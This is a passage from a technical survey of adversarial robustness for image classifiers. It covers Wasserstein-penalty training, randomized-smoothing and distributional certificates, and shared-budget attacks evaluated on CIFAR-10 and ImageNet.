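A certified loss of 0.1 limits the error rate to 14.4%. A certified loss of 0.693 or more gives no limit below 100%. The conversion is also loose. A network that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct answer on every question makes no errors, but its mean loss is 0.105, so the formula still allows an error rate of 15.2%.

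### Experiments on points and digits

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks to separate points near the centre of a plane from points further out, with an empty ring between the two classes. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so an attacker with a limit on the average perturbation gains most by pushing these outwards, and a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the ring. WRM moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or single-step adversarial training did. The boundary was nearly circular with ELU units, for which γ = 2 made the inner problem strongly concave on the training data, but lopsided with ReLU units.

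Their main experiment used MNIST and a small convolutional network with ELU units. They set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. After training, they measured the average squared distance that WRM moved the images and used its square root as the fixed budget ε for three other methods, including PGD training. Every method, including ordinary training, reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images.

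Under Euclidean and ℓ∞ attacks with PGD, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the WRM network made the fewest. This comparison gives WRM one advantage, because at equal ε it trained against a stronger adversary than the other methods did. Testing each method at its best ε would be more informative about the two kinds of budget.

The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. At γ = 0.37 this requires the loss to have an upward curvature below about 0.74 around those images, so the trained network was very flat there. Checking concavity through the second derivatives at each data point is approximate, as Sinha and colleagues say, because the loss may be more curved nearby. Their plot of the certificate against the worst loss found on test data omits the statistical error term, so it shows that the computable part of the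 bound is nearly tight at the trained radius but gives no guarantee for the whole population of digits.

The WRM network also had much smaller gradients near the test images than the other networks. Small gradients can be a symptom of gradient masking, which an attack of 15 gradient steps cannot rule out. The certificate can rule it out where the inner problem is concave, because it bounds the loss even at points that the attack did not visit. Sinha and colleagues also kept weakening the penalty until each network misclassified a particular image of an 8. The WRM network classified the altered image as a 3, and the image looked like a plausible 3 to a person. The same was usually true of the other digits they tried.

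Halving γ to 0.02 times the average image length gave the attacker a larger budget. The inner problem was then not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and the differences between the methods were less clear. Further reductions in γ added less and less robustness against a fixed attacker.

WRM compared less favorably with methods trained for ℓ∞ attacks. To make budgets comparable, Sinha and colleagues set these methods' ε to the average ℓ∞ size of WRM's perturbations. With a small training budget, all the methods performed about equally. With a larger one, WRM was better on clean images and against attacks too small to notice, but worse against large attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones. Euclidean training tends to concentrate each perturbation on a few influential pixels, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel.

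Changing WRM's cost to squared ℓ∞ distance does not solve this, because the guarantee no longer applies. That cost depends only on the pixels that change most, so it adds no curvature in the directions of the other pixels. WRM's theory therefore does not cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that most work on CIFAR-10 uses. For the squared ℓ∞ cost, Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with a step that cuts the largest pixel changes down to a common cap. The cap resembles PGD's projection, but the algorithm recalculates it for each image and step. The results with this heuristic followed the same pattern as before.

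### Balancing a pole

The strongest results came from a task with no attacker. In the cart-pole problem, a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Sinha and colleagues trained one controller in the normal way with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. For the robust controller, they shifted each simulated next state towards a lower reward, minus a penalty for the size of the shift. They then changed the physics and counted how many steps each controller lasted, up to a limit of 400:

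| Environment | Ordinary controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are averages over 1,000 trials, with standard errors below 5 steps. Both controllers lasted the full 400 steps when the change made the task easier. The robust controller also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the shifted states led it to explore more.

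The differences are large, but the experiment does not compare average budgets with fixed ones. Sinha and colleagues left out fixed-budget methods because they saw no well-defined ε to match the average transport cost of WRM's shifts, which changes with the controller's behaviour. They could still have trained fixed-budget controllers at several values of ε and reported the best result.

### How far a guaranteed attack can reach

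The main objection to WRM is that a γ large enough for the guarantees may leave the adversary too weak to matter. The attacker's best point lies where the slope of the loss equals 2γ times the distance moved. If γ > L/2, then

$$\text{distance moved}\;<\;\frac{\text{slope of the loss at the destination}}{L}.$$

A loss with high curvature relative to its slope therefore allows only tiny moves. Deep networks are prone to this because curvature can build up faster than slope from one layer to the next. Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of a network by working through its layers. For a function g followed by a function f, with Euclidean distance, their rule is

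$$L_{f\circ g}\;\le\;S_f\,L_g+L_f\,S_g^2,$$

where S is the steepest slope of each function and L its curvature bound.

Suppose a network has ten layers, counting the loss as the last, and each has a steepest slope of 2 and a curvature bound of 1. The rule then bounds the whole network's slope by 1,024 and its curvature by 523,776. If γ is at least half that curvature bound, every example moves less than 0.002, while the usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If each layer's steepest slope is 1 instead, the total curvature is at most 10 and the limit on movement is 0.1.

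The true curvature of a network may be much lower than these worst-case bounds, but this is hard to check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even the steepest slope of a network is NP-hard to compute, and that loose upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are around a million. Curvature is usually even harder to bound. They conclude that a γ large enough to satisfy the condition keeps the moved images so close to the originals that WRM turns into ordinary training.

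Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, give an idea of how often this happens. They attacked MNIST networks with smooth sigmoid units at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, trying to lower the correct class's score relative to that of a competing class. Like WRM, they replaced the limit with a penalty and allowed only penalties large enough to make the search provably convex. If the solution lies exactly at distance 0.5, it is the worst perturbation within that radius. If even the smallest allowed penalty keeps the solution closer than 0.5, the method cannot certify that it has found the worst one. They repeated the test on networks whose training included an extra term that penalizes the curvature bound:

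| Layers | Clean accuracy, no curvature term | Provably worst attack found | Clean accuracy, with curvature term | Provably worst attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.77% | 5.05% of inputs | 98.30% | 100% |
| 3 | 98.52% | 0% | 97.60% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.22% | 0% | 95.24% | 100% |

The objection thus applies almost fully to the networks without the curvature term, even though they are small and the task is easy. Part of the failure comes from loose bounds, which overestimate curvature more in deeper networks. Networks trained with PGD also had high curvature, so fixed-budget training alone does not produce the flat loss that WRM's theory requires.

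The last two columns are more favorable to WRM. A network can be trained to be flat enough for an exact attack of meaningful size, with a drop in accuracy of between 0.5 and 3 points on MNIST. The drop can be much larger on photographs. Entesari and colleagues extended curvature bounds to convolutional networks and trained several models on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty and a modified cross-entropy loss. A convolutional network reached 61.15% clean accuracy, compared with 79.95% under ordinary training. A fully connected network reached 62.1%, compared with 61.89% under ordinary training, but both figures are far below the 95.54% clean accuracy of the best robust network for Euclidean attacks on RobustBench.

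The alternative is to lower γ and accept that gradient ascent may miss the worst point. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method then becomes a heuristic like the others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared this version of WRM with fixed-budget training on CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, 90.08% for the penalty method and 90.05% for the fixed budget. Under AutoAttack, the penalty method scored 48.86% and the fixed budget 50.26%. The penalty method also took twice as long to train (1,320 seconds compared with 659). AutoAttack at a fixed radius favours the method trained for that radius, but the result gives no sign that the penalty form is better without its guarantees. The same group and others have since developed stronger attacks for small γ.

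Calling WRM principled is therefore fair for small perturbations and smooth, fairly flat networks, where it has an exact attack and a proof of convergence that PGD training lacks. At the perturbation sizes used in most research on image classifiers, both methods depend on gradient searches that may fail.

### A fixed penalty and a changing radius

A second difficulty is that choosing γ does not fix a radius, because the radius corresponding to a given γ depends on the network and changes during training. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) therefore describes WRM as only an approximate way to solve the problem with a Wasserstein ball.

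In the one-dimensional example, the attacker at γ = 2 moved the point from 1 to 4/3, a squared distance of 0.111. If training halves the loss everywhere, to z²/4, the attacker moves the point only to 8/7, a squared distance of 0.020. The squared radius shrinks by a factor of more than five even though γ is unchanged. A network can thus reduce its training loss partly by becoming flatter, which also weakens the attacker it trains against.

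The user can measure the radius afterwards as the average transport cost of the moves. Sinha and colleagues prove that this average on the training data is close to its value under the true distribution when the inner problem is strongly concave and there are enough examples for the number of weights. But a user who needs protection at a radius of 0.5 has to train at several values of γ and see which comes closest, or adjust γ during training. With a fixed budget, the user sets ε directly.

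### Data from unseen sources

The missing radius matters less when nobody knows how much the data will change. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, used the penalty form to prepare networks for images from sources absent from the training data. A street scene in fog differs from the same scene in sunshine at almost every pixel, so pixel distance is a poor measure of their similarity. Volpi and colleagues therefore used the squared distance between features in the network's last hidden layer, which depend more on an image's content.

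Volpi and colleagues train a network, move the training images by gradient ascent on the loss minus the transport penalty, and add the moved images to the training set. Each later round starts from the previous round's images, so the added images can gradually move far from the originals. Volpi and colleagues note that the inner maximization problem is provably concave for linear networks. The method is a heuristic for the deep networks in their experiments.

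Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections of digits. Accuracy rose on three of them, including house numbers from street photographs and digits on coloured backgrounds. It fell on the fourth, USPS, whose scanned digits look much like MNIST's. They suggest that training for distant sources reduced performance somewhat on close ones. Measuring distance between features worked better on unseen data than measuring it between pixels.

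They also trained networks to label the parts of computer-generated street scenes and tested them in other towns, seasons and weather. Their method usually beat ordinary training, and did so consistently when the training images showed only night scenes, which bias an ordinary network towards dark images.

Choosing γ remained difficult because held-out data from the original source cannot show how well a network will do on data from an unknown source. For the digits, Volpi and colleagues trained seven networks, with γ ranging from 1 to one millionth, and used the most confident network's prediction for each test image. This combination was more accurate than single networks in several tests but did not improve accuracy on USPS.

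## Certificates for one input and certificates for average accuracy

A per-input certificate guarantees that no change smaller than some radius alters the classifier's prediction on one image. A distributional certificate bounds from below the average accuracy after the population shifts by any amount within some Wasserstein distance, and it gives no information about any single image. The WRM certificate is distributional, but it bounds the loss rather than accuracy and is only useful for smooth networks whose outputs change fairly slowly with the input. Adding random noise to the inputs gives both kinds of certificate for any network.

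Without noise, certifying an image exactly means proving that the classifier makes no error in the region around it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method at that time worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

Another approach needs less computation and uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If the gap between the two highest scores shrinks by at most L per unit of distance the image moves, an image with a gap of m keeps its label within distance m/L, and finding m takes one forward pass. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, explains that feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention all have a finite L, but training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L, but it is usually far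 too large, so the guaranteed distance m/L is tiny. The approach therefore needs networks designed to have a small, known L.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start from any trained network f and build a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to all the pixel values, repeats this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often:

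$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose f gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and $p_A$ is more than one half. Then g returns A for every image within Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of x. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

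To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the network that would help the attacker most. Moving x by a vector v moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. The attacker wants f to give label A to as little of the moved cloud as possible, but f must still give A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The worst such network labels as A the points that are most typical of the original cloud compared with the moved one. These points form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to v and lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. As the cloud moves towards that boundary, the share with label A falls to

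$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is less than R. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves a share of at least 61%, so A still wins the vote.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone, because f might be this half-space. With more than two classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, notes that this kind of worst-case analysis has outperformed derivations from differential privacy and Rényi divergence.

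For a neural network, $p_A$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that fails with probability at most 0.1%. The number of copies limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

Ordinary networks do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train f with the same noise. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. They certified 500 test images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes:

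| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, at the radii where this σ was best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel value or 8 levels in each of 1,000 values.

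*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a version of Hoeffding's inequality that turns a share measured on a sample into a guarantee about the whole population. For 500 images and 95% confidence, this means subtracting about 6 percentage points from the measured share.

Certifying one image took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours on one graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, although g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

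### A bound on accuracy after a shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the noise without the vote. Their classifier adds noise to an image once and returns f's answer for that single copy. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that this answer is correct, so that the classifier's accuracy is the mean of $\bar h$. For every distribution Q within $W_1$ distance ε of P, they prove that

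$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\,\big|\le\psi(\varepsilon).$$

For Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance,

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)=2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1 .$$

With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.25 lowers accuracy by at most 19.7 percentage points, and a shift of 0.5 by at most 38.3.

The proof begins with one image and a moved version of it at distance t. Adding noise to each gives two overlapping distributions, and ψ(t) is the share of each that lies outside the overlap. The network's output on a noisy copy doesn't depend on which image the copy came from, so if both images have the same label, the probability of being correct differs between them by at most ψ(t). The infinite label cost ensures that every pair in the optimal transport plan has the same label, so averaging over the plan bounds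 the change in accuracy by the mean of ψ(t). Because ψ is concave, that mean is at most ψ of the mean distance. The mean distance is at most ε, so accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

The general $W_1$ bound, ε times the steepest slope, is of little use when a deep network's slope is very large. The noise limits the slope of $\bar h$ to about 0.4/σ for any network, so there is no need to know how smooth f is. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) criticizes earlier distributional certificates for requiring such smoothness assumptions or hard optimization problems.

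The theorem also covers $W_2$ and fixed budgets of the same size, but its bound can be very loose for a fixed budget because it does not depend on how reliable f is on each image. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f is correct on 99% of an image's noisy copies. By the half-space formula, f is still correct on at least 96.6% after any perturbation of size 0.25, a loss of at most 2.4 percentage points. The bound from ψ is 19.7 points.

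Kumar and colleagues computed the certificate in about 25 seconds, with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, on the same model of graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. This is quick because they estimate one average for the whole population, whereas per-input certificates require a separate estimate for each image.

The confidence level needs qualifying because CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so 100,000 samples must repeat some images with fresh noise. The repeats add no information about photographs outside the dataset. With 10,000 different test images and one noisy copy of each, Hoeffding's inequality requires an allowance of 1.9 percentage points at 99.9% confidence.

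### Changes of colour and brightness

Besides Euclidean distance, Kumar and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the size of the transformation that turns one into the other. The distance is infinite if no such transformation exists. Their method requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one transformation with their parameters added together. With this distance, the classifier applies a random transformation instead of adding pixel noise.

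A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate powers of two and rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Doubling the red values, for example, is a shift of size at most 1. With Gaussian noise of σ = 10 on the exponents, one of the tested settings, doubling the red in every image lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. For changes in brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform over a square of side a, and a shift of size ε lowers accuracy by at most ε/a. The experiments use a = 12, so a shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points.

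For some shifts the bound does not depend on ε. If the classifier first rotates all hues by a random angle, an image and its hue-shifted version produce the same distribution of noisy copies, so ψ is zero. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Keeping one colour channel at random and discarding the other two gave 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. These guarantees also apply to each image, because the shift does not change the probability of a correct answer on that image. But the classifier can no longer use the discarded information, and ordinary networks reach about 95% on unchanged images.

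In *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) found similar trends on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

They also tested pixel changes on CIFAR-10. Their attacker finds a small successful perturbation for each image and uses it only if its size is below a threshold, which saves the budget for the most vulnerable images. Under this attack, an undefended network's accuracy was well below the noise-trained network's certified accuracy. This shows that the certificate is informative, but an adversarially trained network would be a harder comparison.

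The theorem also applies when the shift affects the training data. Someone can add small perturbations to published images, for example to protect personal photographs, so that networks trained on them do badly on clean images. Because the theorem holds in both directions, a network's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on held-out perturbed images minus ψ(ε). With enough noise, small perturbations cannot make the data useless for training, although the noise lowered accuracy substantially.

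### From certified radii to average accuracy

Per-input certificates also imply a distributional one. Suppose a classifier is correct and certified at radius r on a share a of the inputs. Then under any $W_p$ shift of size δ,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;a-\Big(\frac{\delta}{r}\Big)^p .$$

To prove this, consider the optimal transport plan and let D be the distance that a random input moves. A certified input can only become an error if D is at least r. The mean of $D^p$ is at most $\delta^p$, so by Markov's inequality

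$$\mathbb{P}(D\ge r)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[D^p]}{r^p}\le\Big(\frac{\delta}{r}\Big)^p .$$

In the worst case, all these inputs are certified, which gives the bound. With a = 60%, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, guaranteed accuracy is 35% for $W_2$ and 10% for $W_1$. Under a fixed budget of 0.25, it is 60%, because no input can move as far as r.

The bound cannot be improved using only a and r, because an attacker achieves it when every certified input has an error exactly at distance r and the classifier is wrong on the rest. At δ = r, the bound is useless for any finite p. Attacks suggest that the loss of accuracy at equal budgets is real, not just a weakness of the proof. At 8/255, Le and colleagues lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 55.5% under a fixed budget, 25.2% under a $W_2$ budget and 12.9% under a $W_1$ budget.

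Certificates at several radii give a better bound than a certificate at one. Ho-Nguyen and Wright's knapsack calculation uses each input's distance to an error, and replacing that distance with a certified radius can only underestimate the perturbation an attack needs. The σ = 0.5 classifier in the ImageNet table has 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. Under a $W_2$ shift of 0.5, the first figure alone guarantees 12% accuracy, the second alone guarantees 12.75%, and both together guarantee 17.25%. Causing errors on the 18% of images with certified radii between 1 and 2 takes at least 0.18 of the attacker's squared budget of 0.25, and the remaining 0.07 is enough for only 1.75% of images at radius 2.

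Under a $W_1$ shift of 0.5, the same calculation guarantees only 3% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives a higher guarantee at that shift. If f were correct on single noisy copies as often as the vote is, 57% of the time, the theorem would guarantee 18.7%. The actual guarantee is probably somewhat lower, because voting corrects some of the mistakes f makes on single copies.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines distribution shift with a similar split. One parameter limits how far most of the mass may move, and another limits the share that may move anywhere. When that share is zero, the allowed shifts form a $W_\infty$ ball. By the Markov argument, every $W_p$ shift of size δ is a shift of this kind, with distance r and share $(\delta/r)^p$, for any r. The method returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a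 chosen probability. Increasing the distance makes the sets larger but leaves that probability unchanged, while increasing the share lowers the probability.

### Why the reverse inference fails

Suppose 99 of 100 images lie at distance 10 from the nearest error and one lies at distance 0.001. Under a $W_2$ budget of 0.25, the attacker can move the images a total squared distance of 6.25. Moving the vulnerable image to its nearest error uses almost none of this, and the rest is enough to move only 6.25% of another image's mass to an error. Worst-case accuracy is therefore 98.9%, yet an attacker can change the prediction on the vulnerable image with a perturbation of 0.001. The 98.9% figure does not identify the vulnerable image, so it cannot certify any individual image.

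If the classifier is deterministic, an average guarantee limits how many images are vulnerable, because the guarantee also holds for a fixed budget of the same size. A guaranteed accuracy of 98.9% at radius 0.25 means that at least 98.9% of the images are still classified correctly after any change of up to 0.25. This conclusion fails for Kumar and colleagues' randomized classifier, because an accuracy of 60% may mean that 60% of images are always classified correctly or that every image is classified correctly 60% of the time.

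### Later distributional certificates

Some recent work obtains the slope limit without changing the original network. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses verification software to compute a proved limit for a specific trained network, then combines it with the Wasserstein radius to bound the expected loss after a shift. Unlike smoothing, this adds no noise at prediction time, but the bound on the loss is loose if the verified limit is loose.

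*Concave Certificates* (2026) contrasts such bounds with estimates based on the loss's gradient at the data points, which are not true upper bounds. For the same reason, fast first-order estimates of accuracy under attack are not certificates at any finite ε.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds an allowance for sampling error to the training objective. It proves a guarantee against both this error and attacks, but the guarantee holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes less demanding substitutes for per-input certificates. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over the data.

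### Attacks on one person and changes after deployment

Someone who wants a system to misread one patient's scan does not care about its accuracy on other patients, so the patient needs a per-input certificate. In use, the system has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. If that image has a certified radius R and the original lies within R of it, the classifier gives both the same label. The certificate does not guarantee that this label is correct, because the classifier may mislabel the original.

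An attacker may also be satisfied if the classifier gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the vote so close that the classifier abstains. A hospital would then need another way to read the scan.

Kumar and colleagues' single noisy prediction is a poor choice against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If each prediction is correct with probability 95%, the chance of at least one error in twenty submissions is 64%.

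A distributional certificate is better suited to an operator who is about to replace the cameras in a large system and wants to know how far accuracy could fall. The new cameras will change some images more than others, and a fixed budget would have to cover the largest change. The operator can photograph the same scenes with both cameras and set ε to the average distance between the paired images, plus an allowance for sampling error, because this average is an upper bound on the $W_1$ distance. The guarantee covers average accuracy across the whole system, so errors could still fall mostly on one group of people.

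It also covers only changes to the inputs. With an infinite label cost, a population in which one class becomes more common is infinitely far from the original, so no finite ε includes it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much such changes can matter for classifiers that answer only when they are confident. It measures precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct. In one test on requests to a virtual assistant, precision fell to 75.3% when 30% of requests were outside the system's scope. Exact reweighting of the data restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

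Changes in the correct answers were harder to handle. If 5% of the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same, the change can't be detected from the inputs. Restoring precision to 91.3% required newly labelled data and roughly halved the share of requests answered. When 10% of the correct answers changed, the recalibrated system stopped answering requests.

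## Testing image classifiers against an attacker with an average budget

AutoAttack is the standard test for fixed budgets, but in 2023 there was no equivalent for average budgets. Bai and colleagues observed that year that even researchers who trained networks against a distributional adversary tested them with fixed-budget attacks. Bai's group built an attack that shares one budget among all the test images and ran it on public networks from RobustBench. Le and colleagues later attacked some of the same networks with a stronger method.

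### How fast the worst-case loss grows

Bai and colleagues' attack comes from an approximation for small budgets like the one that Gao and colleagues proved. Let V(ε) be the highest mean loss over the $W_p$ ball of radius ε, so that V(0) is the ordinary mean loss. Then

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

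The term o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues proved the formula for every finite p above 1 in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020), and Bai and colleagues extended it to p = ∞.

The slope Υ follows from a short calculation. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss's gradient at image i. Moving that image a small distance $t_i$ in the best direction raises its loss by about $t_i g_i$. The attacker therefore wants to make the mean of $t_i g_i$ as large as possible while keeping the mean of $t_i^p$ at or below $\varepsilon^p$. By Hölder's inequality the mean of $t_i g_i$ is at most εΥ, and the attacker reaches this value with

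$$t_i=\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

When p = ∞, q is 1 and every image moves by ε. When p = 2, q is also 2 and each image moves by a distance proportional to the size of its gradient.

If two images have gradient norms 1 and 3 and ε is 0.1, a fixed budget moves both by 0.1 and raises the mean loss by about 0.2. Under a $W_2$ budget, Υ is √5, or about 2.24, so the images move by 0.045 and 0.134 and the mean loss rises by about 0.224.

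The formula does not hold in general for p = 1, because the growth of the loss then also depends on slopes far from the data, as in logistic regression.

Bartl and colleagues studied many kinds of uncertain models, including those that banks use to price options. Their theorem also lets the decision-maker choose new parameters for each radius, but to first order this is no better than keeping parameters that were optimal at radius zero. If several sets of parameters tie for the lowest ordinary loss, the best choice is the one with the smallest Υ.

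They proposed Υ as a measure of a neural network's robustness that depends on neither the architecture nor any particular attack. Because Υ uses only the gradients at the data points, a network with masked gradients would get a good score without being robust.

Sauldubois (2026) derived an explicit second-order term in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*. Such a term could indicate when the linear formula stops being accurate, but it would probably need second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack.

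### An attack with a shared budget

Bai and colleagues turned the rule for $t_i$ into an iterated attack, W-PGD. Each step moves every test image according to

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,h\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)\big)\,\Big(\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}\Big).$$

The function h gives the direction of the step, which is the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ distance and the gradient scaled to length 1 for Euclidean distance. The factor after h sets how far each image moves relative to the others. When p = ∞, this factor is 1, so with ℓ∞ distance the step is the same as in ordinary PGD.

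The projection differs from PGD's because the images share a limit. It multiplies all the perturbations by one common factor so that the distance between the original and altered test sets becomes ε. Computing that distance exactly would require solving an optimal transport problem over 10,000 images at every step, so Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own altered version. This pairing is one possible transport plan, so the distance it gives is never below the true Wasserstein distance, and the attack never exceeds its budget.

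The choice of loss mattered much more under an average budget than under a fixed one. Cross-entropy has its largest gradients on images that the network already misclassifies, so W-PGD would waste much of the shared budget on them. This is harmless under a fixed budget, because perturbing one image does not reduce the budget for the others.

The scale-invariant loss in AutoAttack, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), has the same problem. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores. For a correctly classified image the DLR loss is

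$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

which lies between −1 and 0. For a misclassified image, $z_{(1)}$ replaces $z_{(2)}$ in the numerator, and the loss can become arbitrarily large if three wrong labels have nearly equal scores. Bai and colleagues therefore introduced a rectified version, ReDLR, which equals DLR on correctly classified images and zero on all others. Its gradient vanishes once an image crosses the decision boundary, so the attack stops pushing that image.

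The table gives average accuracies over the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ℓ∞ distance, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean distance, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| $W_2$ budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| $W_2$ budget, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| $W_2$ budget, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The optimal $W_2$ attacker always does at least as much damage as a fixed-budget attacker with the same ε. Any $W_2$ accuracy above AutoAttack's is therefore the result of a poor attack, and three of the four accuracies for cross-entropy and DLR are above it. Only ReDLR produces the large drop that the theory suggests, 12.2 percentage points for ℓ∞ and 14.1 for Euclidean distance.

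Bai and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet.

The order of the networks changed too. At 8/255, a network by Wang and colleagues was more accurate under the fixed budget, with 70.69% against 66.11% for a network by Gowal and colleagues. Under the $W_2$ attack, Gowal and colleagues' network was ahead, with 59.34% against 55.17%. The reversal could also occur if the attack happens to work badly on one of the two networks, so a stronger attack is needed to settle the comparison.

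### Estimating accuracy in about a second

Running W-PGD for 50 steps took 1 to 12 hours per network on one graphics card, so Bai and colleagues used the slope Υ to estimate accuracy under attack much faster.

Let A be clean accuracy and $A_\varepsilon$ accuracy under the worst attack. Let C be the mean loss on the images that the network classifies correctly and W the mean loss on the others. If an attack turns a correct answer into a typical wrong one, it raises the loss on that image by about W − C. A total rise of V(ε) − V(0) can then pay for only a limited number of errors, which gives the lower estimate

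$$A_\varepsilon\;\gtrsim\;A-\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-C}.$$

Suppose A is 90%, C is 0.2 and W is 2.2, so that V(0) is 0.4. If the worst-case loss is 0.6, at most a tenth of the images can become errors for a rise of 0.2, and the estimate is 80%. To avoid searching for the true V(ε), Bai and colleagues replace it with V(0) + εΥ or with the loss after a single attack step, whichever gives the lower estimate. Accuracy after that single step also gives an upper bound at any radius, because accuracy after any attack does.

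For 100 images, both calculations together took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture. AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds.

The fast estimates of accuracy under attack are close at small fixed budgets. For a ResNet-18, a small residual network, PGD lowered accuracy from 84.59% to 72.74% at 4/255, and the estimated range was 69.7% to 74.8%. The estimates are looser for a $W_2$ budget. Even at 1/255, the estimated range for the same network was 69.7% to 82.6%, while accuracy under W-PGD was 81.3%.

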